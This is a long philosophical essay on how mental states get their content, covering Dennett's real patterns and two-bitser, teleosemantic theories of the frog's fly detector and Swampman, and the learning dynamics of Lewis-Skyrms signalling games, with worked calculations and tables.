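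In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993; not the neuroscientist who wrote with Hacker) thinks the stance should require such generalisations. On his view, we should credit an animal with beliefs and desires only if they unify behaviour that nothing simpler unifies. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical doesn't qualify. An animal might qualify if it runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to many different smells and sounds, and these occasions have only a chance of food in common. Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, which Bennett's requirement excludes. Bennett complains that the word "stance" makes Dennett sound "less of a realist and more of a libertine" than he is.

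Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that one theorist's unifying concept may strike another as an inflated name for a list of reflexes. So we need a way to tell a real pattern from a list.

### Bars made of dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, had already proposed one. He had a computer print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which made five black bars. The program also added random noise, ranging from 1 per cent in frame D to 50 per cent in frame F, according to notes on an anthology edited by Bedau and Humphreys.

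Listing the colour of all 900 dots in a frame takes 900 bits. Dennett says the data contain a real pattern if there is a shorter description that loses nothing. For frame D, one could say "black and white bars, except for the following dots". Identifying one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so nine exceptions take 90 bits, and stating the rule about bars takes a few more.

Dennett says that the descriptions of the other frames will be proportionally longer. But frame B has about 90 exceptions, so a list at ten bits each would already take 900 bits and save nothing. The bars in frame B pass his test only with a more economical code. If a fraction $p$ of the dots are wrong at random, the best code for the exceptions needs about

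$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

bits, which gives the figures in the last column.

| Frame | Dots that don't fit the bars | Bits for a simple list | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 (1%) | 90 | 73 |
| B | 90 (10%) | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 225 (25%) | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 297 (33%) | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 900 |

So the bars are real in frames A to E, though in E only if we can state the rule in fewer than about 77 bits. They aren't real in F, although the same program printed it.

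A pattern can pass this test without anyone noticing it. If we rewrote frame B as a string of letters and digits, we would probably see no order in it, but the short description would still exist. Dennett says a pattern is real if there is such a description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He calls his position mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which we can't find by cutting an object open but are useful for describing real forces.

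The test also explains what is wrong with Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program that takes no input. His two states are lists of the rock's conditions, so a description that uses them is no shorter than the data.

But a black bar isn't about anything, so a pattern can be real without having content. Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At the next step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, will be on if exactly three are, and will be off otherwise. In principle, we could build a computer out of such cells and have it play chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about $10^{13}$ cells for a machine of roughly this kind. We could predict its next move by calculating what happens to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but if we realised it was playing chess, we could just look for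 a good move.

The short description here mentions threats and checkmate, which seems to give the machine's states content. But we could describe the machine just as briefly as simulating a war whose armies happen to move like chess pieces. This is the problem of the AND gate on a larger scale. Compression shows that there is something to interpret, but we can't use it to choose between two interpretations with the same structure.

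Dennett accepts a more disturbing kind of tie. Brown and Jones agree about most of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, but they treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better, but Jones can count this as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. If both make equally good predictions in the long run, Dennett says, there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really had, and the choice of pattern would be "up to the observer". He admits that in her last moments the evidence would favour Brown, but only if we looked at details that neither interpretation covers.

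### A coin detector in Panama

Believers in original intentionality think there is such a further fact. Dennett argued against them in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) using the example of a soft-drink machine he called the "two-bitser", after "two bits", American slang for 25 cents.

A vending machine goes into a certain state when somebody inserts a US quarter. It also goes into this state for some worthless metal discs, and we call those cases mistakes because its owners want quarters. Suppose somebody ships it to Panama. American mints made some Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The machine still responds to the same objects in the same way, but its new owner wants quarter-balboas, so it makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter.

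Dennett considers when the meaning of the machine's state changes. If Panama's Pepsi-Cola dealer chose the machine because it could detect balboas, the machine is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, the state means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use. Opening the machine wouldn't settle the matter, even if we found a counter still showing how many coins it had accepted in America.

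Searle, Fodor and Dretske can accept all of this, because they think that such a machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett therefore imagines that you want to see the year 2401, so you hibernate for four centuries inside a robot that has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. It will make its own plans, some of which may harm you. Dennett argues that if the robot's states still have only the content they derive from your purposes, then we are in the same position, because on the biologist Richard Dawkins's view, natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. He concludes that our content derives from natural selection, and that where selection leaves open what a state is for, nothing else determines what it means.

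One defence of original intentionality appeals to what people seem to know about their own minds. Suppose Jones travels to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When he sees one, he seems to be either wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse, however anyone else interprets him. Dennett thinks there need be no more of a fact about which he is thinking than there is about the machine in Panama. Jones may be certain that he is thinking "horse", but that doesn't show that his thought excludes animals he couldn't tell from horses.

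A better defence of original content is that the Pepsi-Cola dealer can give the machine a purpose because he has one, whereas natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. Dennett agrees, and he regards this as an advantage because the chain of derived content then ends with something that doesn't need an interpreter. He still says that natural selection has a kind of intentionality. But if that only means that selection produces well-designed creatures, then our content isn't "derived" in the same sense as the machine's, which came from somebody who already had content. A defender could reasonably call ours original content with a natural explanation. Dennett's other conclusion still stands, however, because a natural explanation might not determine exactly what each of our thoughts is about.

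Bennett rejects both intrinsic content and the claim that content must come from natural selection. People attributed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and occasionally at bits of bark in the wind. If it also catches flies in other ways but otherwise ignores bark, this is evidence that it wants flies and that snapping at bark is a mistake. If a frog catches flies only by snapping at small dark moving things, we may have no such evidence. Bennett thinks this doesn't matter much, as long as we can identify errors in more complex behaviour.

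He also complains that the coin detector is too simple, because it doesn't do anything to get coins. Dennett replied that he had deliberately chosen a case where nobody would expect a deeper fact, and he challenged his opponents to say what more complicated creatures have that would supply one. Bennett's flies are a partial answer, since an animal that does more gives us more ways to rule out interpretations. But they don't show that only one interpretation will be left.

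Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, put the challenge in practical terms. He argued that engineers won't be impressed to hear that their robot lacks intrinsic intentionality unless you can show that it will blunder about or destroy itself as a result. That demand is fair if intrinsic intentionality is supposed to improve the robot's performance, but Searle doesn't claim that it would.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

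In 1971 Dennett sometimes sounded as if he held that a thing has beliefs only when somebody interprets it. An infinite regress refutes that theory. If Ann has beliefs only because Bob interprets her, Bob must have beliefs about Ann, so somebody has to interpret Bob, and somebody else has to interpret that person. It doesn't help if Ann interprets Bob in return, because each would need to have beliefs before the other could.

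The reply is that having beliefs requires only that an interpretation is *possible*. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. Similarly, the hunting behaviour of dinosaurs had a pattern that someone could have described by saying what the dinosaurs wanted and noticed, although nobody was around to do so.

This reply has to explain what makes an interpretation possible without assuming understanding. Otherwise it explains belief by what an imaginary believer would say. Short descriptions seem to offer a way to do this, but "she wants to get her queen out early" is useful only to someone who knows chess. Dennett takes his definition of a pattern from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who measures a description by the length of the program a computer would need to reproduce the data. By that standard, the description's length has to include everything the reader contributes, including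 the ability to work out what a rational player would do.

An ordinary chess program meets this standard for chess, because it can find good moves without any part of it understanding anything. A program for people would have to be far longer, but it could apply to billions of lives, so it might still be much shorter than a full list of what everyone does. The reply therefore works if a mechanism can do everything that an interpreter does. Dennett has to assume this anyway if he is to explain the intelligence that he provisionally takes for granted.

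Chaitin's measure also depends on the programming language we use. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This difference hardly matters for a lifetime of behaviour, but it could reverse the result for a frame of 900 dots. So an animal can have beliefs without an interpreter, but if two interpretations are about equally good, which one we accept still depends partly on us.

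### From the frog to its optic nerve

Taking the stance means treating a whole animal as having beliefs, but it doesn't follow that each belief is a separate thing in the animal's brain. Fodor thinks the pattern in our behaviour is real only if it matches a pattern of structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Dennett thinks many small processes could produce the pattern without any part matching a particular belief. He illustrates this with a second set of frames, in which black dots cluster loosely around five positions. A program repeatedly picks three dots, one above another, and gives all three the colour that most of them have. Sharp-edged bars gradually appear, although the program contains no instruction to draw them.

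In *Brainstorms*, Dennett mentions a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. That description helped predict the program's moves, but no line or data structure in the program represented the idea that the queen should come out early.

The frog's optic nerve presents the opposite problem, because we have found a state and want to know its content. Suppose we decide, from everything the frog does, that it mistakes a drifting seed for a fly. If the firing means "fly", the signal from the eye is false, but if it means only "small dark moving thing", the error came later. The frog snaps either way, so we can't use the intentional stance to find out where the error occurred.

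The fibre does only one thing, which is fire when something small and dark moves past. By Bennett's standard, it is like the sea creature that waves its tentacles at a chemical, and we have no reason to take the intentional stance towards the fibre alone and credit it with a belief. If its firing has content at all, that content must come from the fibre's role in the frog, which we can describe only by looking at what the tectum does with the signal.

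## Content fixed by biological function and by the mechanisms that use a state

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau argue that the signal from the frog's eye needs a consumer, such as the tectum, but not an interpreter. In their view, the purpose of the consumer's response sets the standard for whether the signal is correct. If the tectum's job is to get the frog fed, it can do that job only when there is really something to eat.

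Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics. Fred Dretske reached a similar view by asking what a state is supposed to indicate. All three have to explain how a part of an animal can have a function that nobody gave it.

### Functions that nobody assigned

A doorbell with a faulty wire may ring when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ring to mean that somebody is at the door, because that's what doorbells are for. As Feser (2010) explains, Dretske accepts that a doorbell's function comes from us, but suggests that living things have natural functions, which come from their biological needs.

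The usual account of such functions, the selected-effect account, defines them by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped animals' ancestors survive and reproduce, which is partly why animals still have hearts. The noise didn't help, so it is only a side effect.

On this account, a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. A trait also needn't usually perform its function. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, though very few do. Functions can also lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of penguins, whose flippers are no longer for flying although their ancestors' wings were.

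### Bacteria and a bar magnet

Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating is much the same as what he had earlier called carrying information, so a state can't indicate something false. But it can fail to indicate what it is supposed to, and Dretske counts that failure as misrepresentation.

In 1986 he looked for a simple example of "nature's way of making a mistake". Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so the bacteria swim down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If someone holds a bar magnet in the right place above them, they swim up and die.

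The magnets seem to have given the bacteria the wrong direction for safe water. Dretske saw that we could also say the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They did this correctly even near the bar magnet, so on this description there was no error. The history of natural selection doesn't seem to support one description over the other, since the magnets helped earlier bacteria find safe water *by* following the field.

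Even if the bacteria could also find safe water by sensing light, their internal state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", which is the disjunction problem again. Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing, so that no fixed list of signs could be the content. A critic can reply that the creature has learned only a limited number of signs at any given moment, so we can still list them. The requirement also seems to imply that senses that work without learning can't make mistakes. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition, although he still thought that a state's content could explain behaviour only if the animal had learned to use that state.

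Dretske's strict standard for information causes another problem. If the frog's fibre sometimes fires at seeds, its firing never indicates flies in his sense, so selection can't have favoured it for indicating flies. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that the way it fails points towards a better theory.

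### What the consumer's response needs

Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) starts from the other end, with the mechanism that responds to the state. Her method has roughly three steps:

1. Find out what the consumer does in response to the state.
2. Look at the past occasions when this response helped the creature's ancestors, so that selection preserved the consumer.
3. Ask what had to be the case on those occasions for the response to help. That is the state's content.

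A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, supposes that two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights brought in nectar because there was nectar 400 metres away in that direction, so the dance means that there is nectar there. If a farmer has since mown the flowers, the dance is false. The flights also depended on gravity, but so did the flights after every other dance, so gravity isn't part of what this one means.

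A signal can have this kind of content even if it is usually wrong. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Suppose that only one slap in twenty is a response to a real predator, and that a beaver loses one unit of energy by diving and a hundred by failing to dive from a real predator. Over twenty slaps, a beaver that always dives loses 20 units and one that never dives loses 100. Selection will favour diving, and the slap will mean "danger" although it is false 95 per cent of the time.

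Millikan applies the same method to the bacteria. In a passage quoted in *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007), she advises concentrating on the systems that react to the magnets. Swimming along the magnetic field helped earlier bacteria only when it took them to water with less oxygen. The state therefore means that safer water lies in that direction, and the bar magnet makes it false.

Millikan has more difficulty allowing for errors that occur every time. It might turn out, for example, that nothing is really coloured and that our experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this. If seeing fruit as red helped our ancestors to find ripe fruit, then on Millikan's theory the experience represents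 whatever fact about the fruit explains this help. But then the experience was true whenever it helped in that way, so it can't have been a useful illusion all along.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

Frogs will also snap at a small pellet if it moves past them in the right way. Whether the eye's signal is then false depends on whether it means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

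Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose that all the flies around the frog are small dark moving things, and all the small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at one is then as useful as snapping at the other, so we can describe the detector's function either way.

Under Millikan's method, the frog's signal means "food". Snapping helped the frog's ancestors because it fed them, and it made no difference whether the food was dark or whether it was a fly. So the signal is false when a pellet sets it off.

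Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that the frog's signal means something like "small dark moving thing". She bases its content on what sets off the signal, whereas Millikan looks at what the tongue does next. In her view, a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye has never been able to respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured frogs for doing so. It favoured frogs that responded to a certain size, darkness and movement, because things with those features were often edible.

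Neander argues that the signal is about the object rather than the light, although the eye responds to both. On her account, selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

Neander also appeals to how scientists explain vision. They generally assume that an animal's visual system represents a thing's surface features before deeper facts, such as whether it is food. Lettvin and colleagues remarked that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving. Saying that the frog's visual state represents a "small dark moving thing" helps explain why the frog ignores this food and snaps at a pellet, while saying that it represents "food" doesn't.

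She also objects that Millikan's method makes the content far too specific. An infected fly might kill the frog, and so might a crow standing nearby. If the content is whatever had to be true for snapping to help, it should be something like "food that isn't infected, with no crow around". Millikan replies that the eye's signals could mean this only if the eye picked up signs of infection and of crows. This is a reasonable reply, because the look of a small dark moving thing carries information about food but not about infection. But Millikan now relies on what the eye can detect as well as on what the consumer needs.

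Neander's account still allows for error. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. The three answers compare as follows, with two invented cases added.

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | true | true | true |
| A small dark beetle that the frog can eat | false | true | true |
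| A moving pellet | false | false | true |
| A large pale slug, in a brain-damaged frog | false | true | false |
| An experimenter's hand, in a brain-damaged frog | false | false | false |

"Fly" is the least popular answer, perhaps because frogs eat other things. Manolo Martínez defends something close to it. He thinks the signal represents the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value so often occur together.

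Paul Pietroski made up a story that counts against "food". The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. By Millikan's method, the brain state means that there are no snorf about. Yet if you plant a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu will eagerly join them. Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence, and points out that what a state represents needn't be what causes it. By Neander's method, the state means "red", which seems much more plausible.

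For a signal so close to the eye, I think Neander has the better case. When a frog swallows a pellet, something has gone wrong with its feeding, but its eye has done everything that selection favoured it for doing. Bergman suggests that we could instead accept that the content is partly indeterminate, much as it is indeterminate how few hairs make a man bald. He argues that this needn't make human beliefs indeterminate. The signal would still be more than a correlation, because it is false on all three answers when the frog snaps at a hand.

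### Shea's wider range of functions

Evolution gave the frog's eye specific functions, but much of what people and other animals represent is learned. Shea's example is learning to recognise the song of a loon, a water bird. Evolution gave us a general ability to find patterns in sounds, but that ability doesn't determine whether the newly learned state is for detecting loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound waves.

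Shea therefore lets other processes supply functions. A mountain chickadee is a small bird that hides food and comes back for it later. It can find the food from different starting points and in different conditions, so Shea calls getting the food a *robust* outcome. It is also a *stabilised* one, because getting food in the past helps to explain why the bird does it now. Earlier meals kept this bird alive, rewarded it for searching in the right way, and helped its ancestors to reproduce. Any one of these would be enough to make getting the food a function of its behaviour. (Shea also accepts functions that come from deliberate design.)

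Shea holds that there is content only if something inside the system helps to explain how it achieves such outcomes. An internal state may do this because it correlates with something, such as the colour of a surface. A set of states may do it because relations among them match relations in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The content is the condition or structure that figures in the explanation.

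This gives an answer about the rat whose "east end" cells an experimenter stimulates while the rat is at the west end of a track. If the match between these cells and places explains how the rat normally finds food, then the burst of firing misrepresents where the rat is, even if the rat smells the food and goes the right way. We judge the burst by what cells of this kind do for the rat in general, not by whether the rat makes a mistake this time.

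Shea also expects errors to spread in a particular order. Suppose a brain works out how a whole surface is moving by first representing the colour and motion of each small patch. A mistake about a patch's colour may then cause a mistake about the surface, but not the reverse if signals pass in only one direction. Experimenters could look for this pattern, which would be hard to explain if contents were only a convenient summary of what the animal does.

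But he denies that the magnetic bacteria represent anything. The field turns the bacterium and the bacterium swims the way it is facing. Adding that the magnets represent safe water explains nothing more. He makes the same point about describing a rifle's firing pin as telling the cartridge that someone has pulled the trigger. Some critics still find Shea's requirements too weak, because a plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness already achieves a minimally robust outcome.

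### Is a consumer a homunculus under another name?

Teleosemanticists sometimes invite the suspicion that a consumer must first know what a signal means, which would reintroduce a homunculus. Millikan has occasionally called consumers "interpreters", and Shea describes views like hers in terms of what a consumer takes a representation to mean.

Shea replies that this reverses the order of explanation, since the consumer's response is part of what gives the signal its meaning. A bee in the hive needs only a disposition to fly a certain way after a certain dance, and doesn't have to work out what the dance means.

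I find this convincing for bees and frogs, but it is harder to apply to a brain in which most states affect only other internal states. If we say that one state is true when it leads to a true later state, we first need to know the later state's content. The chain has to end in something whose success we can describe without mentioning content, such as eating. Papineau treats human beliefs this way. My belief that there is food in the fridge is true if going to the fridge will satisfy my desire for food. That desire is for whatever effect selection or learning favoured it for producing. Shea is less optimistic about finding distinct consumers in the brain, because its connections run forwards, backwards and sideways. This is one reason his theory doesn't require them.

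These theories try to explain how a state gets its content. None of them explains how a tectum aims a tongue or how a bee gets from seconds of waggling to metres of flight. That work falls to people who can break such abilities down into simpler mechanisms.

### Do functions depend on us?

Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that functions exist only for observers. When we call pumping blood the heart's function, he says, we rely on our view that survival is good. If we thought that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump. If Searle is right, teleosemantics still needs an interpreter, for the function instead of the signal.

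On the selected-effect account, the heart's function wouldn't change even if everyone came to love the noise it makes. Hearts would still exist because they pumped, whatever people valued. Searle anticipated this reply, but thought that defining functions by causes alone reduces them to causes and loses the idea that a heart is *supposed* to do anything.

Teleosemanticists can accept most of this. They need a difference between performing a function and failing to perform it, and the history of selection provides one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they don't think that claims about functions imply anything about what ought to happen. A heart can fail without doing anything blameworthy, and a signal can be false even if nobody cares that it is.

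Searle's objection is stronger when selection favoured a trait for a series of effects. Neander imagines antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found richer pasture in summer, so they were healthier and had more young. All of these effects helped the new haemoglobin spread. If we pick one as *the* function because it interests us, the function does depend partly on us. Neander and Millikan each have a rule for choosing the relevant part of such a history, but their rules give different contents in the frog's case, and we can't tell from the history which rule to use.

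So the theory repays a large part of the debt of content, because it explains how a state can be wrong when nobody is there to interpret it. It hasn't fully explained why the state has exactly one content and not a closely related one. (Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that selection produces only responses, without content, a charge that Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, try to answer.)

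### A man without a past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to make witty remarks about philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a selected-effect account no part of him has a function. If content depends on function, he doesn't believe, want or see anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* informally surveyed philosophers and found that this implication was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

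Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs. The intuition that he does have them could be mistaken, just as people in 1700 may have mistakenly found it obvious that there could be water without H₂O. They think having beliefs depends on history, as being somebody's sister does. An exact copy of your sister, made by lightning, wouldn't be your sister. But we have an independent reason to think sisters need parents in common, whereas people don't normally mention evolution when explaining what a belief is.

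Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. This protects the theory, but if something else could also be a belief, it is less clear that Papineau has told us what a belief *is*.

Other philosophers define function without appealing to a trait's history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart has a function from the start.

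Shea takes a middle position. Content is supposed to explain why a creature succeeds or fails, and nothing counts as success or failure for Swampman when he first appears. But he soon starts to eat, avoid cars and learn from his mistakes, and these activities give him functions even though he has no evolutionary past. Landau and Keren think a similar answer could apply to language models, which learn but didn't evolve.

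It is still odd that Swampman should have to wait for his states to have content. When he first reaches for a cup of coffee, his brain may be in exactly the same state as Davidson's when Davidson sees a cup and wants it. If Swampman is conscious, it presumably seems to him that there is a cup in front of him, so his state seems to have content. Dretske answers that consciousness also depends on history, so a new Swampman has no experiences. Neander and Papineau think he could have an experience that feels just like Davidson's experience of seeing a cup but isn't yet about anything.

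## Signalling games and the difference between a message and a command

A bee's dance is useful only if other bees respond to it in the right way, and their response is useful only if some bee dances. Teleosemantics explains what the dance means once both habits exist, but not how the habits came to match. Signalling games are mathematical models of how such habits can come to match even though no bee could propose a code.

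### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969). He was defending the idea that words have their meanings by convention, which Quine had attacked because people seem to need a language before they can agree on anything. According to *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020), Lewis began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea.

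In Lewis's game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act fits the state. Suppose the receiver can guard either the road or the shore. The sender has four possible rules: Revere's code (one lantern for land, two for sea), the reverse code, always one lantern, or always two. The receiver also has four: follow Revere's code, follow the reverse, always guard the road, or always guard the shore. If the British are equally likely to come by land or sea, two of the sixteen combinations succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other twelve succeed half the time. Revere's code and its reverse work equally well, as long as both sides use the same one.

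Lewis assumed that the players are rational and know this about each other. A code then lasts because neither player can do better by changing only his own rule. The assumption is reasonable for people signalling with lanterns, but as Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, these players already have thoughts about things. Lewis's game can therefore explain how lanterns get their meaning from people, but an explanation of all content would also have to explain the intelligence that the game assumes.

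The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped the assumption that the players are rational. In his version, either senders and receivers who coordinate well have more offspring, who inherit their rules, or each player repeats what has worked before.

### Learning a code from urns

In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied a very simple kind of learning. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, sends the signal or performs the act it stands for, and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If they fail, they change nothing.

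Here are three possible rounds with the lanterns:

1. The British come by sea. The sender draws "one" from the sea urn and shows one lantern. The receiver draws "shore" from his urn for one lantern, so they succeed and each adds a ball.
2. The British come by land. The sender again draws "one". The receiver's urn for one lantern now holds two "shore" balls and one "road" ball, and he draws "shore". They fail.
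3. The British come by land again. This time the sender draws "two", the receiver draws "road", and they succeed.

| | Sender: land | Sender: sea | Receiver: one lantern | Receiver: two lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | one, two | one, two | road, shore | road, shore |
| After round 1 | one, two | one, one, two | road, shore, shore | road, shore |
| After round 2 | one, two | one, one, two | road, shore, shore | road, shore |
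| After round 3 | one, two, two | one, one, two | road, shore, shore | road, road, shore |

The players have begun to learn the reverse of Revere's code. To find their chance of success in the next round, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of "one" and "two" balls in the land urn, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for the sea urn. The receiver's urns always contain matching numbers, because both players add balls on the same occasions. The chance of success works out as

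$$\frac12+\frac{(ad-bc)^2}{2(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

After the third round, $a$ and $d$ are 1 and $b$ and $c$ are 2, so the chance is $\frac12+\frac{9}{162}$, or about 56 per cent. It never falls below a half, and it equals a half only when $ad=bc$, that is, when the sender is equally likely to show one lantern whichever way the British come. Argiento and colleagues proved that the players can't remain stuck there. Random draws upset the balance, and the players' successes then tend to increase the imbalance. With probability 1, their rate of success approaches 100 per cent, and they are equally likely to end up with either code.

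This can take a long time. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006), three out of 1,000 runs still had a success rate below 80 per cent after a million rounds, though these also approached a perfect code in the end. The players need not understand anything, and *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) points out that they need not even know they are communicating.

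### When players don't learn a perfect code

The proof applies to two equally likely states, with two signals and two acts. Barrett found that with more states, many runs failed to reach a perfect code, even when the states were equally likely and there was a signal for each state. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight.

In one failed run with three states, the sender used two signals as synonyms for the first state and a single signal for both other states. The receiver responded to this shared signal with the second act 62 per cent of the time and the third act 38 per cent of the time. The players always succeeded in the first state and about half the time in the others, for an overall success rate of two thirds. Neither player could do better by changing only their own rule. For example, if the sender had switched to one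 of the synonyms in the third state, the receiver would have responded with the first act.

Argiento and colleagues left open whether such players were stuck or just learning slowly. Hu and colleagues later proved that learning can settle permanently on an imperfect code. Changing the learning rule can help. In Barrett's simulations with four states, 78 per cent of runs succeeded when players only added balls after a success, but 99 per cent did when they also removed a ball after each failure.

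Even with two states, natural selection can preserve a population in which nobody communicates if one state is more likely than the other. Suppose the British come by land nine times out of ten. A receiver who ignores the lanterns and always guards the road succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the senders also ignore the route, with half showing one lantern and half showing two, a receiver who starts responding to the lanterns will succeed only half the time.

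Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his book *Signals* (2010), he takes this back: "I was wrong." He mentions some ways evolution can avoid the problem. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated that a little random mutation, at equal rates in senders and receivers, guarantees signalling as long as the more common of two states has a probability below about 0.78. The rarer state can also matter more. If a predator is present only a tenth of the time, but responding correctly to it is worth nine times as much, then always ignoring predators and always fleeing work equally well, so neither is a good alternative to communicating.

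Human players have similar difficulties. According to *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups of people quickly developed conventions in the simplest game, but were less likely to do so with more than two states or with unequal probabilities. This doesn't show that animals learn in the same way, since people bring a lot of understanding to any game.

### Measuring content by changes in probability

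Suppose the players do settle on a code. Skyrms describes the content of a signal by how much it changes the probability of each state, which he measures as

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{state given the signal})}{P(\text{state})}$$

If land and sea are equally likely, and one lantern raises the chance of land to 90 per cent, the figure for land is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about +0.85, and the figure for sea is $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about −2.32. Skyrms takes the content to be the whole list, (+0.85, −2.32). The average, $0.9\times0.85-0.1\times2.32$, is about 0.53 bits. If two lanterns are equally reliable as a sign of sea, this average is also the mutual information between the signal and the state.

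Dretske requires a signal to make something certain. Skyrms treats that as a special case, in which the signal reduces the probability of some states to zero and its content is that one of the remaining states obtains.

However, his measure makes it hard to explain how a signal could be false. If the British come by sea and the sender shows one lantern, the list is still (+0.85, −2.32). That list already allows for a 10 per cent chance of sea, so the lantern isn't false. A signal's content excludes a state only if nobody ever sends the signal in that state, so the content is always true. Isaac (2018) defends a similar measure, but as a theory of natural meaning, which can't be false on Grice's account anyway.

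The measure also does not depend on what the receiver does. If the players follow opposite codes and so always get the act wrong, the lanterns carry as much information about the British as they would if both players used the same code.

### Functional content

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) keep Skyrms's idea for one kind of content and add a second, which they call functional content. They work out how well each player would do if the receiver ignored all signals and always chose the act that was best for him on average. They then look for states in which the players use the signal and both do better than this baseline. These states are the signal's functional content, provided selection or learning keeps the code in place and the receiver doesn't respond to every signal in the same way. If several states qualify, the three give more weight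 to those that occur more often with the signal and those from which the players gain more.

In one of their examples, males advertise their quality to females. Mating gives any male a payoff of 2, and gives the female 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is not. If they don't mate, each gets 1. Signalling reduces a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½.

Suppose a third of the males are of high quality. All of them signal, and so do half of the low-quality males. Females accept half of the males who signal and none of the others. No male or female can do better by changing strategy alone. The signal raises the probability of high quality from a third to a half, so in Skyrms's terms its content is about +0.58 for high quality and −0.42 for low quality. Since the signal doesn't rule out either quality, it is never false.

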